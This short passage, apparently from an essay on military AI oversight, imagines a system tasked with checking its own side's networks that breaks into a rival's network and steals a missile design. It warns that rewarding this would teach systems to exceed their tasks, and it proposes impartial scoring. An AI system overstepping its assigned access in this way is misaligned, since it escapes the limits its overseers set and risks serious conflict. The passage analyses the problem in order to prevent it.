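Rivalry could also lead officers to reward a system for exceeding its task. Suppose a system that was supposed to check A's own networks enters one of B's and returns with the design of a new missile. The officers would find it very hard to throw the design away. If they record the task as a success, and developers later train on successful tasks, the system will learn that exceeding its task is rewarded. The officers should therefore record a failure whatever they do with the design. But an officer whose promotion depends on results against B has a strong reason to record a success, so someone whose career does not depend on those results should do the scoring.
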